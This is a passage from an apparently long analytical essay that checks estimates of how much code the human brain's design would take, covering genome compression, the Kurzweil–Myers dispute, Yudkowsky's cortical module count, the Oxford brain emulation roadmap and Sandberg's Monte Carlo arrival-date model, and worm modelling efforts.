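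### How far the genome compresses

Programs that compress DNA try to predict each letter from the letters before it. When a stretch repeats an earlier one, the program can store little more than a reference to the earlier copy. When it cannot predict the next letter, it uses about two bits to store it, the same as without compression.

The genome is much less predictable than Kurzweil supposed. Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, compressed the complete human genome to about 539 million bytes, the best result at the time in a public benchmark. That is a reduction of about 30 percent, whereas Kurzweil's estimate requires 94 percent. If 539 million bytes replaces his 50 million, his remaining steps give about 11 million lines of code instead of one million.

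Better software seems unlikely to close the gap. In *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020) had already reduced a human genome to 561 million bytes, so the later gain was small. In *Hecate*, Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026) cite a 1999 finding that longer context soon stops helping a program predict the next part of a protein. They see this as a tight limit on compressing a genome by itself, though the stretches that do not code for proteins leave some room for improvement.

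Kurzweil's 50 million bytes is easier to defend as an estimate of how much DNA matters to the organism. Lossless compression has to preserve every letter, including those that can change without any effect. Geneticists identify the letters that matter by comparing species. Harmful mutations tend to die out, so important letters change less than others over millions of years. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) discusses a comparison of 240 mammals which found that evolution has preserved at least 332 million letters, or 11.6 percent of the human genome. At two bits each, they take up 83 million bytes. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier estimate of 253 million letters, or 63 million bytes.

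Kurzweil was therefore roughly right about the amount of functional DNA, although compression does not produce his number. The measurement is still rough, because the researchers who compared the 240 mammals could pinpoint only 101 million of the preserved bases individually, and nobody knows what half of those do. Two bits per base is also a maximum, because some positions work equally well with more than one letter.

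### The brain's share and the length of a line

It is harder to check whether half of the genome's design belongs to the brain, because most genes work in several organs. *Limbic Expression of mRNA Coding for Chemoreceptors in Human Brain* cites data from the Human Protein Atlas, which records where in the body each gene is active. Of the 19,613 human protein-coding genes, 14,518 (74 percent) are active in the brain. *Brain transcriptome atlases* gives a figure of 80 percent for mammals in general.

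Far fewer genes are particular to the brain. In the same atlas data, 1,460 genes are more active in the brain than in other tissues. Sjöstedt, Fagerberg and colleagues (2015) applied a stricter test in *Defining the Human Brain Proteome Using Transcriptomics and Antibody-Based Profiling*. They counted only genes with at least five times the activity and found 571, about 3 percent of all protein-coding genes.

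The table applies these shares to Kurzweil's 50 million bytes, as if the DNA outside genes divided up the same way.

| Design counted as the brain's | Share | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Genes active in the brain | 74% | 1.5 million |
| Kurzweil's assumption | 50% | 1 million |
| Genes more active there than elsewhere | 7% | 150,000 |
| Genes at least five times as active there | 3% | 60,000 |

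The smallest shares are too low for this purpose, because a gene that also works in the liver may still be essential to building a brain. The largest share includes genes for routine tasks that every cell performs, such as producing energy. A model of the brain's signals might not need those genes. Half is a reasonable guess, and the true share can be at most twice that.

The figure of 25 bytes per line may introduce a larger error. Kurzweil compared compressed DNA with ordinary program text, which is repetitive and would also compress well. If a typical line compressed to 10 bytes, 25 million bytes of design would require 2.5 million lines.

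### The dispute over what the genome specifies

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers argued that Kurzweil's calculation was wrong from its first step because the genome does not contain the brain's design. He described the genome as a set of molecular tools and conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. Each cell's behaviour depends on its neighbours and its own history, and a brain forms through a vast number of these interactions. In programming terms, Myers said, the genome is the data and the organism's development is the program.

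Myers used the example of RHEB, a small protein that helps to control how cells multiply. It is a chain of 184 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Its sequence does not reveal its function, which biologists discovered by altering one protein and measuring what happened to others. Myers claimed that Kurzweil would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes, and another brain protein, FABP7, to 8.

Those byte counts are unfair to Kurzweil. Myers seems to have divided the number of amino acids by 16, the ratio of 800 million to 50 million, but the average saving across the whole genome may not apply to every gene. Three DNA letters specify each amino acid, so the DNA for RHEB takes up 138 bytes, and protein-coding DNA compresses poorly. The example still works without the mistaken arithmetic, because a programmer with all 138 bytes still wouldn't know what the protein does.

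Myers also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get a complete description of its functions. Software has since become good at predicting the shape a protein folds into, a problem he listed as unsolved, but working out everything a protein does still requires experiments.

Kurzweil replied that Myers had misunderstood the purpose of the calculation. In the reply, which Myers quotes in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Kurzweil said that he was answering the claim that a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines of code, and that he had never proposed to build one by decoding the genome. He also corrected the reported date, saying that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one.

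In the same reply, Kurzweil also argued that the design is small because the brain repeats itself. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. The cortex repeats a more complicated module for recognising patterns about a billion times. Since the cortex has some 20 billion neurons, that allows only about 20 per module. Kurzweil acknowledged that the connections between modules also hold information, but thought they were highly repetitive too.

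Myers agreed that the cortex consists of broad arrays of similar elements, but pointed out that no two of its neurons are exactly alike. The genome does not specify those differences, and he thought a working brain needs them. He also argued that if a process starts with a small amount of information and later interactions keep adding more, the starting amount does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that all the games and operating systems that run on it must be simple, even though a perfect copy of the processor would not come with any games.

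In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil, though he thought Myers was too harsh. Kurzweil had limited his claim to the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella objected that no such brain exists, because the brain's parts organise themselves in response to use. The visual cortex needs visual input, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the language areas need to hear language.

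Novella also thought Kurzweil was too quick to dismiss the differences between modules. Novella accepted that the argument might work for the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view, but he knew of no such simple layout in the regions for abstract thought. Each repeated module has its own meaningful connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

These objections are strongest against using the genome to estimate the size of a program for an adult brain, because an adult's knowledge, like the games in Myers's analogy, comes from outside and no count of the genome can include it. They are weaker against using the genome to set a limit on innate design, because a process that receives nothing from outside can produce only what its starting information and rules determine, however intricate the result. Random variation does not change this much. *Decoding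 the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that chance events during development affect the brain in ways nobody could predict from the genome. Programmers would not have to reproduce one baby's accidents, since they could use a random number generator, which takes very little code.

Novella's examples do make the limit harder to interpret. If the visual cortex needs images to form properly, programmers have to supply images as well as code. They might not have to write more code, but they could not build and test the design before thinking about the environment.

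### Description length and the machine that reads it

A precise definition of how much information something contains makes the dispute easier to settle. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that makes a given computer produce it. A string of a million ones has a very short description, "print 1 a million times", while a string of a million random digits usually has no description much shorter than the string itself.

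The length of a description depends on its encoding. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* calculates that a table with one bit for every possible pair of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take 10²² bits. Only about 10¹⁴ of those pairs are connected. A list of those connections, with about 36.5 bits to identify each target neuron, describes the same wiring in 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly three million times fewer than the table.

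The genome's rules for wiring are even shorter. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compares development to decompressing a file, with cells carrying out the rules partly by guiding growing nerve fibres. It describes an artificial version in which a small neural network generates the connection strengths of a larger one, so only the small network has to be stored.

A compressed file is useless without the software that opens it, and its size depends on what that software already contains. For example, Silva and colleagues report that a compressed human genome takes up about 580 million bytes, but only about 4 million, or 1/145 as many, if the recipient already has another human genome to use as a reference. The sender can then transmit just the differences, which Szewczyk and Rahmann put at about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6 percent of the genome.

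Mathematicians express this dependence as an inequality. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest description of x for machine A, and K_B(x) the same for machine B. Then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes machine A imitate machine B. The value of c depends on the two machines but not on x. For very long descriptions c hardly matters, but for a description of only 25 million bytes it could be the larger part.

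In the case of the brain, machine B is a fertilised egg growing in a womb, and x is the design of a newborn's brain. Machine A is an ordinary computer, which has no proteins or cells. A computer program that grew a brain from the genome would need both the genome's instructions and a simulator of development:

length of program ≤ brain's share of the genome + simulator of development

Kurzweil's million lines include only the first term on the right. Myers was in effect referring to the second term when he said that the program is development and the genome is only data. Nobody knows how large the second term is.

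A description of the egg cell could in principle be short, because the laws of physics that govern its molecules are short enough to write down and the genome already includes the instructions for making its proteins. But description length doesn't measure how long a program has to run, and a program that followed every molecule would need an impossible amount of computing power.

A practical simulator would replace most of the physics with rules about how cells and proteins behave, and biologists would have to discover each rule. If each of the 14,518 genes active in the brain needed 100 lines of rules, the simulator would take about 1.5 million lines, more than Kurzweil's entire estimate. That number is only an illustration, since a protein's behaviour depends on many other proteins in the same cell.

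Programmers could instead skip the brain's development and write out the rules of the finished newborn brain. The inequality implies that some program no longer than the genome's share plus the simulator can produce that brain, but people might be unable to read that program or find it by studying neurons. A direct description that people could understand and maintain might be much longer.

Kurzweil's stated purpose was to show that the brain's innate design does not need trillions of lines of code. The genome makes a number that large hard to believe, but it does not support a figure as exact as one million lines.

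### Counting 25,000 modules in the cortex

In *Human-level software crossover date*, a mailing-list message sent nine years before Kurzweil's talk, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to count the brain's software from its anatomy. He took his figures for the cortex from the MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences. Each half of the cortex has about 52 areas, which differ in the thickness of their layers. Some areas contain about half a dozen smaller regions called maps. Neurons that lie close together in one map often connect to neurons that lie close together in another, so Yudkowsky assumed that each map carries out a stage of processing. He counted six maps in every area, for a total of 624 across both halves.

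He then supposed that each map has 40 modules, each with its own job:

2 × 52 areas × 6 maps × 40 modules = 24,960

He treated each of these roughly 25,000 modules as a separate piece of design produced by evolution and counted it as one function point, a unit for measuring software by what it does. He expected the brain to reuse the same design many times below the level of the module.

The figure of 40 is an assumption. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how many modules a map contains and was not sure this level of organisation exists. He also left out the cerebellum and other parts of the brain outside the cortex, hoping that the cortex was a large enough share for a rough estimate.

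His figures for macrocolumns, which are clusters of neurons up to a millimetre across, are inconsistent. He began with 500,000 macrocolumns in the cortex, or about 800 per map. His final breakdown has 40 modules per map and 100 macrocolumns per module, which makes 4,000 per map, five times as many. It also implies that the cortex has about 100 billion neurons, instead of the 20 billion he started with. With 800 macrocolumns per map and 100 per module, each map would have eight modules instead of 40.

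Yudkowsky did not convert function points into lines of code. The ratio depends on the programming language, so the table uses 50 and 100 lines per function point as illustrative rates.

| Modules per map | Basis | Function points | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 macrocolumns per map, 100 per module | 5,000 | 250,000 to 500,000 |
| 16 | 800 macrocolumns per map, 50 per module | 10,000 | 500,000 to 1 million |
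| 40 | Yudkowsky's assumption | 25,000 | 1.25 to 2.5 million |

At 3,000 lines per person-year, the last row comes to about 420 to 830 person-years. One function point per module may also be too low, because a component with its own inputs, outputs and files would count as several.

Yudkowsky said his total would be enough only if the programmers knew exactly what they were doing and the software for AI were roughly analogous to the software in the brain. He didn't think the second condition held, writing that the two were "not even vaguely" analogous. He expected general intelligence to need 15 to 40 separate systems, compared with about 100 in his breakdown of the brain, and he thought the brain offered little guidance about how much code each AI system would take.

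Despite its title, Yudkowsky's message gives no date for human-level software. Calculating one would require the number of programmers and the time needed for research, and he estimated neither. He offered the message as a contribution to what he called the "Moravecian quest for crossover dates", after Hans Moravec, a roboticist who tried to predict when computers would match the brain.

### Whether the two estimates support each other

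Yudkowsky checked his count of modules against the genome. He guessed that 2 percent of the genome is useful and that 30 percent of the useful part specifies the brain. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, so about 20 million of them, or 5 million bytes, would specify the brain. Each of 25,000 modules would then get 800 base pairs, enough to specify a protein of 266 amino acids.

This is a weak check, because he got the 200 bytes per module by dividing one guess by another. With eight modules per map, the same DNA would provide about 1,000 bytes per module, which is no less plausible. Modules also don't each have their own stretch of DNA. Most genes are active in many places, and the same gene can help build thousands of structures.

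His 5 million bytes is a fifth of Kurzweil's 25 million, mainly because he assumed so little useful DNA. If Rands and colleagues are right that evolution has preserved 8.2 percent of the genome, his method gives 19 million bytes. With the 332 million bases that Ponting discusses, it gives 25 million, the same as Kurzweil's figure.

The match between the two estimates is partly a coincidence. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky each multiplied a figure for the whole genome by a guess at the brain's share, which was one half for Kurzweil and 30 percent for Yudkowsky. If either had guessed differently, the estimates would no longer match, and no measurement would have contradicted the new guess.

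The count of cortical modules could provide independent support because it starts from anatomy. At 50 to 100 lines per function point, it gives 1.25 to 2.5 million lines, close to Kurzweil's one million. But that total assumes 40 modules per map, and Yudkowsky's own figures for macrocolumns allow a fifth of that. The count also doesn't measure how complicated each module is. If a typical module needed 10,000 lines instead of 100, the total would be 250 million.

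Both estimates assume that the brain uses each piece of design many times. The genome's small size supports this assumption and makes a program of millions of lines more plausible than one of trillions. But neither calculation is precise enough to distinguish one million lines from fifty million.

### Finding a short program

If a million lines were enough, programmers who knew what to write could write them in about 330 person-years, but the program's length does not limit how long it could take to work out what to write. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, a number with about 60 million digits, so nobody could find the right one by trying them all. Mathematicians have also proved that there can be no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given result.

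Researchers would look for the design one piece at a time, using experiments to rule out most of the possibilities. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil's preferred example was Lloyd Watts, who had modelled about fifteen regions of the human auditory system in software. Watts drew on the work of dozens of neurobiologists and compared his model's performance with tests of human hearing. Researchers can make such progress when they know a region's inputs and outputs and can test it separately. By Kurzweil's own account, the brain has hundreds of regions with different neurons, connections and principles of operation.

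The hearing system is relatively easy to study because experimenters can play a sound and measure the response. Novella expected the regions for abstract thought to be much harder, since nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a word, or even how complicated that problem is. He also doubted that the success of the Human Genome Project was a good guide to progress on the brain, because sequencing the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as sequencing the first, whereas each advance in understanding the brain tends to reveal more complexity. Speech recognition, his other example of diminishing returns, is now a weaker example because it has improved greatly since 2010.

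Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate. In 2002, he said that in a conservative scenario, researchers would have a detailed model of the human brain within 25 years, or by 2027. In his 2010 reply, he set the somewhat different goal of understanding the brain's basic principles by about 2030. Myers objected that a forecast of exponential growth needs a starting point, and that Kurzweil had not said how much researchers already knew or how they would measure the rest.

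Testing would also take time because, as Kurzweil acknowledged, a simulated brain does nothing useful until it has learned. If a program for a newborn's brain had a mistake in the part that supports language, programmers might not notice it until the program had spent the equivalent of a year or two listening to people. Turing's child machine had the same problem. Faster computers could shorten each trial, but only if the programmers could also speed up the simulated environment.

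The research could easily take more effort than the programming. If a thousand scientists needed thirty years to work out what the million lines should be, that would be 30,000 person-years, about ninety times the effort of writing the code.

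## The Oxford roadmap and its model of arrival dates

Turing, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky each estimated the length of a program but gave no figure for the research needed to find it. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the abilities needed to emulate a brain and asked how far away each one was. In 2014, Sandberg turned the list into a statistical model of when emulation might arrive, with a median date of 2064.

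### A list of abilities in place of a line count

An emulation project has to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom divided these three abilities into about twenty smaller ones. Scanning includes preserving the tissue, cutting it into pieces without losing track of the fibres that cross the cuts, and imaging it finely enough to see the thinnest fibres. Interpreting the scan includes processing the images and working out the mathematical rules that describe how the neurons behave. Simulation needs memory, processors and fast communication between them, plus a virtual body and surroundings for the brain to interact with.

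The Oxford roadmap predicted that the body and surroundings would be fairly easy to simulate. Software from computer games would probably be good enough for early tests, and even a convincing world for all the senses would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for the brain.

Researchers can work on all the abilities at the same time, but some attract far more money than others. Computers get faster because people buy them for games and business, whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Few researchers work on software that recognises types of neuron and works out the properties of synapses, and there is little commercial demand for it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress on poorly funded abilities like these was the hardest to forecast.

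### Levels of detail and their computing power

The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, from a few hundred abstract modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for levels 3 to 10 in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. They multiplied the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update one part and by the number of updates per second. At level 5, for example, the program divides each of 10¹¹ neurons into about 10,000 compartments and calculates the voltage and electric currents in each one:

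10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ updates per second = 10²² FLOP/s

| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s | Date, ordinary computers | Date, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | the firing of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | voltages and currents within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | also small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
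| 7 | also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | also where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |

Level 10, which follows individual molecules, would need 10⁴³ FLOP/s. The dates are the earliest years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers of each speed to be affordable. They assumed that FLOP/s per dollar would increase tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

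Some of these entries need correcting. Both columns of dates are supposed to assume a budget of $1 million, but the dates in the last column match the roadmap's formula for supercomputers only if the budget is $100 million. With $1 million, they would be about seven years later. The inputs for level 4 (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 updates per second) multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸, which would delay that level by another four to six years. However, the roadmap's 10¹⁵ connections are three to six times AI Impacts' count of synapses, and using the lower count would make the date earlier.

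Errors of this size matter less than the choice of level, which nobody knows how to make. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that parts of an early emulation might need level 8 or 9. Going from level 4 to level 6 requires ten million times as much computing power and delays the arrival date by 25 years for supercomputers and 45 years for ordinary computers.

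Emulation is feasible only if some level of detail is sufficient. A program can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits, because small changes in the currents don't alter the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. If the brain has no scale separation, and tiny molecular events keep changing what a person does, a model that leaves those events out is not an emulation.

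Coarser models need less computing but more understanding, because someone has to work out which details can be left out. For example, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard model of a firing neuron, take about 1,200 operations per millisecond of activity. In 2003 Eugene Izhikevich published a simplified model that takes 13 operations and still reproduces the main firing patterns. If that model were good enough for an emulation, the reduction in computing would equal 7 to 13 years of hardware progress on the roadmap's trends. It would not be good enough if the chemistry inside neurons affects the exact timing of their signals in ways the simpler equations miss.

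Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. This agrees with their supercomputer dates. With ordinary computers, meeting that date would take a budget of $1 billion, which brings the estimate for level 5 forward from 2068 to 2049.

### The labour of interpreting a scan

Sandberg and Bostrom did not estimate how many lines of code or programmers would be needed, but they listed what software must do to interpret the scans. It must align images of neighbouring slices, remove noise, fill in damaged areas, trace the outline of every cell, find the synapses, sort the cells into types, estimate their properties, work out which cells connect and store the results in a database.

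In 2008 people still did most of this by hand, and tracing cell membranes took one to two hours per cubic micrometre (a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across). The roadmap puts the volume of a human brain at 1.4 litres, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres. At 2,000 working hours a year, tracing all of it by hand would take

1.4 to 2.8 × 10¹⁵ hours ÷ 2,000 = 0.7 to 1.4 trillion person-years

This is about ten times the effort of writing one line of code for every synapse. Nobody has proposed tracing the whole brain by hand, and Sandberg and Bostrom dismissed manual tracing as too slow even for small pieces of cortex. But the estimate shows how much depends on automation, since software that did 99.9 percent of the tracing without mistakes would still leave about a billion person-years of work.

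The Oxford roadmap predicts that programmers will succeed with much of this software, because medicine and industry already use similar image processing. It expresses less confidence about inferring a neuron's behaviour from its appearance, which it calls the hardest and least understood problem. "Silent" synapses, for example, lack the receptors to respond to a normal signal but look the same as working ones under an electron microscope. Neurons with similar shapes can also fire differently. The roadmap describes a database of cortical neurons that records 135 electrical, 234 geometric and 51 genetic properties for a cell, but a scan of the cell's shape directly supplies only the geometric ones.

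Researchers also need a way to check the interpretation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested growing artificial neurons in a computer, cutting the result into virtual slices and giving the slices to the software. Because the true wiring would be known, every mistake would show up. They compared the neuroscience of 2008 to the early days of programming, when people looked for errors mainly after something had gone wrong.

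The program that runs the finished model may be simpler than the ones neuroscientists use now. General-purpose brain simulators such as GENESIS and Neuron have grown complex partly because researchers keep wanting new features. Once the basic neuroscience was settled, an emulation might not need that flexibility. On this view, most of the effort goes into software for reading the scan and finding the rules, and much less into the simulator.

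### How the 2014 model works

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined these uncertainties into a probability distribution. In a Monte Carlo model, a computer repeats the same calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, so the spread of the answers reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. Each run of Sandberg's model draws:

1. a level of detail, centred on level 5 with a spread of about one level
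2. a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1 to $10 million as likely as $100 million to $1 billion
3. a trend in computing power per dollar, which rises and eventually levels off
4. a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning and interpreting a whole brain begins
5. a scanning time, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10
6. a neuroscience time, with a standard deviation of 30 years, for learning to turn the scan into a running model

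The first three draws determine when a project can afford a fast enough computer. The arrival date is then

arrival = latest of (hardware date, start + scanning time, start + neuroscience time)

About one scanning time in six is negative, and the model drops the minus sign. This raises the average from 10 years to nearly 12.

A single run can be worked by hand if the roadmap's formula for ordinary computers replaces Sandberg's levelling curve. Suppose the run draws level 5 and a budget of $100 million. The project needs 10²² FLOP/s, so each dollar has to buy 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10⁸ million. In the roadmap's formula, a dollar in year t buys

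2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) ÷ 5.6) million FLOP/s

Setting this equal to 10⁸ and solving for t gives

t = 2007 + (5.6 ÷ 0.88) × log₁₀(10⁸ ÷ 2.33) ≈ 2055

Suppose also that research starts in 2026, scanning takes 14 years and neuroscience takes 25. The scan is then ready in 2040 and the neuroscience in 2051. The project has to wait for the computer, so emulation arrives in 2055.

If the same run had drawn level 4, which needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the computer would have been affordable by 2030. Neuroscience would then be the last obstacle, and emulation would arrive in 2051. By then the $100 million computer would cost about $50,000, so $1 million would pay for around twenty emulations at once.

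Sandberg thought this difference affected how much warning society would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will probably emulate smaller animals first, so everyone can see human emulation coming. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress, and cheap computers would already be available. In the most extreme tenth of the runs delayed by scanning or neuroscience, $1 million buys 10¹⁶ emulations when the technology arrives, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such cases.

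### What 100,000 runs gave

Sandberg's main results use data on computing progress that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Earlier versions of the paper used a 2001 data set by the economist William Nordhaus. Sandberg also tried an exponential curve, which never levels off.

| Result | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
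| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 | 2101 to 2129 |
| Arrives before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | not given |
| Never arrives | 20% | 51% | none |
| Hardware is last | 56% | 32% | nearly always |
| Neuroscience is last | 35% | 51% | rarely |
| Scanning is last | 8% | 17% | rarely |

The median dates count only the runs in which emulation arrives. With the Koh and Magee data, 80 percent of runs succeed and half of those do so by 2064, so the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 percent. It reaches 60 percent in 2080. With the older data, the median is five years earlier, in 2059, but fewer than half of the runs succeed, so the chance of emulation by then is about 25 percent.

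Unlimited exponential growth gives the latest dates because a simple exponential follows the average pace of computing over many decades, while the levelling curves can follow the faster growth after 2000 before they flatten. Changing the growth curve alone moves the median date by 51 years, without any new information about brains.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to an early version of the levelling curves, in which the cost of computing stopped falling by about 2040. He found it very implausible that artificial computers would remain more expensive than brains forever, since brains seem far from the best possible design. He also objected to the fixed range of budgets, which in effect assumes that the economy stops growing. Both criticisms apply to the runs in which emulation never arrives, and Sandberg warned against treating the share of such runs as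 a serious estimate.

At the other extreme, some of the curves rise too far. The model's 90 percent range for computing power per dollar in 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer that stores its bits in single atoms. At the top of the range, one dollar would have to buy 3 billion tonnes of such computers. The model also leaves out the cost of energy, although in some runs a single emulation uses more electricity than the world now produces.

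There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he equates roughly with level 7. The roadmap's figure for level 7 is 10²⁶ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁰ MIPS. If the mistake is in the calculation and not just the text, the hardware dates are too late.

### Where programming would enter the model

None of the six draws is for programming. Sandberg counts the image-recognition software as part of neuroscience, along with experiments and testing, and he allows no time for writing the simulator. The model also doesn't specify how many programmers or researchers would be needed, so nobody can use it to calculate person-years.

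This omission matters only if the program is long. If it needs a million lines, as Kurzweil estimated, a hundred programmers could write it in a little over three years, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 30 years. A trillion lines would take a million programmers 330 years, and programming would be the last obstacle in almost every run of the model. By leaving out programming time, Sandberg in effect sided with those who expect the program to be short and the research to be difficult.

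Sandberg had some basis for estimating the scanning time, since he regarded scanning as an engineering job comparable to sequencing the human genome, which took about a decade. He had no such basis for the neuroscience time, which he wrote depends on funding, on whether researchers happen to choose methods that suit the brain, and partly on luck. Forecasters can't estimate it in the usual way, from how long similar projects took, because nobody can tell which projects are similar until they know what kind of problem scan interpretation is. Sandberg expected this to become clear "too late to be useful".

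The model also assumes that the problem has a solution. It treats scanning and neuroscience as independent apart from their shared starting date, although better scans would probably speed up neuroscience. Sandberg described the result as mostly a combination of his own guesses and recommended treating it with a great deal of skepticism. The model's advantage over a single guess is that anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how the date changes.

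### Revisions since 2014

*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) addresses a similar question with a fixed deadline of 2063. The four technologies it lists as necessary are close to the roadmap's: scanning, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment. Unlike the roadmap, it also considers how society might respond to emulation. It treats the development of tiny probes that collect neural data as one of the two greatest uncertainties.

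Nine years later, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reported on another Oxford workshop and stated that, as far as the organisers knew, nobody had done a comprehensive evaluation since 2008. Sandberg co-chaired the workshop, and the institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers. The organisers had come to think that human-level AI might arrive sooner than expected, and they wanted to know whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation. Their stated aims included reviewing the technology and outlining the remaining steps, but not producing a new distribution of dates.

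The speakers disagreed widely about the time required. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He suggested that a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million, and that the type of neural network behind language models might learn to interpret the brain's structure. In Sandberg's 2014 model, emulation has a 2.4 percent chance of arriving before 2040. McIntyre's proposal depends on AI shortening the time needed for the neuroscience, which the model can represent only as a random draw that happens to be short.

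Other speakers saw more work ahead. According to Foresight Institute, Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation argued that more data would not be enough, because the number of possible combinations grows explosively when researchers try to estimate a model's parameters. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, pointed out that researchers lack computational models of glia, the brain's other main class of cells. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation might need glia but that adding them would be a minor problem. If Jolivet is right, the neuroscience time should be longer.

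The workshop's first prize, a $3,000 grant, went to a survey of scanning methods. The second, of $2,000, went to a plan to find the simplest set of neurons that researchers could emulate and check for a stored memory, and a third project received $1,000. Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman also considered the existing roadmaps outdated. In November 2024 they began the work that led to the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

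## What worm, fly and mouse brain models have required

Sandberg's model in effect assumes that the program for a brain is short, and models of animal brains offer a way to check this. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a fly model from 2026 has 172,433, about 570 times as many. Modeling the fly has still progressed faster than modeling the worm, though it should be far harder if software effort grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

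### The worm's 302 neurons

Biologists have had the worm's complete wiring diagram since 1986, and computers have been able to simulate 302 neurons for at least as long. Yet *Looking At Progress On C. elgans*, an online discussion from 2011, turned up only three attempts at a complete simulation: one at the University of Oregon around 1997, one called the Perfect C. elegans Project, and one at Hiroshima University around 2004. The opening post lists 16 researchers who had worked on the problem. None of the projects got very far, and their builders filled gaps in the data with guesswork or automated searches for values that worked.

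The coordinator of a newer project, OpenWorm, joined the same discussion. His group had just published a structural model of all 302 neurons and planned to connect it to a simulated body, then use the body's movements to check whether the neurons were working correctly. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) describes the work as reliant on volunteers, with reproducing the worm's behaviour in a variety of environments as one of its long-term goals. A project overview, *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018), has 19 authors, whose employers include universities, an accounting firm and a defence company. The number of authors gives little idea of the person-years involved, because volunteers may contribute a few evenings or several years.

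OpenWorm's programmers set out to write a framework rather than a single model. An earlier paper, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes software for producing a family of worm models, with parts that researchers can swap. One component generates versions of the nervous system at different levels of detail. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) explain in *c302* that they built it this way because nobody had determined how much detail a model needs to reproduce the worm's behaviour. This uncertainty creates programming work, since a team that knew the right level of detail could write a single model.

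Most computer models of the worm were built to explain how it moves, and none reproduces everything it does. An October 2026 paper about the fly described a simulation of the whole worm as something an open project was still building.

The wiring diagram was not enough because it leaves out what the neurons do with their inputs. David Dalrymple, then a graduate student trying to emulate the worm, compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with everything but the wires erased. The worm's connectome does not show, for example, which synapses excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. Later recordings of the worm's neurons showed that activity does not spread as the anatomy would predict, partly because neurons also signal outside the wiring by releasing chemicals that act at a distance.

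Dalrymple proposed to find the missing information by disturbing single neurons thousands of times in living worms and recording how the others responded. He put the chance of a complete working simulation of the nervous system at 76 percent by June 2014 and 99.8 percent by 2020, but none existed by either date.

The author of the opening post was much more pessimistic. He guessed that the worm would need 35 years in all, that it involves a hundredth of the discovery needed for a human, and that early success would attract ten times as many researchers:

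35 years × 100 ÷ 10 = 350 years

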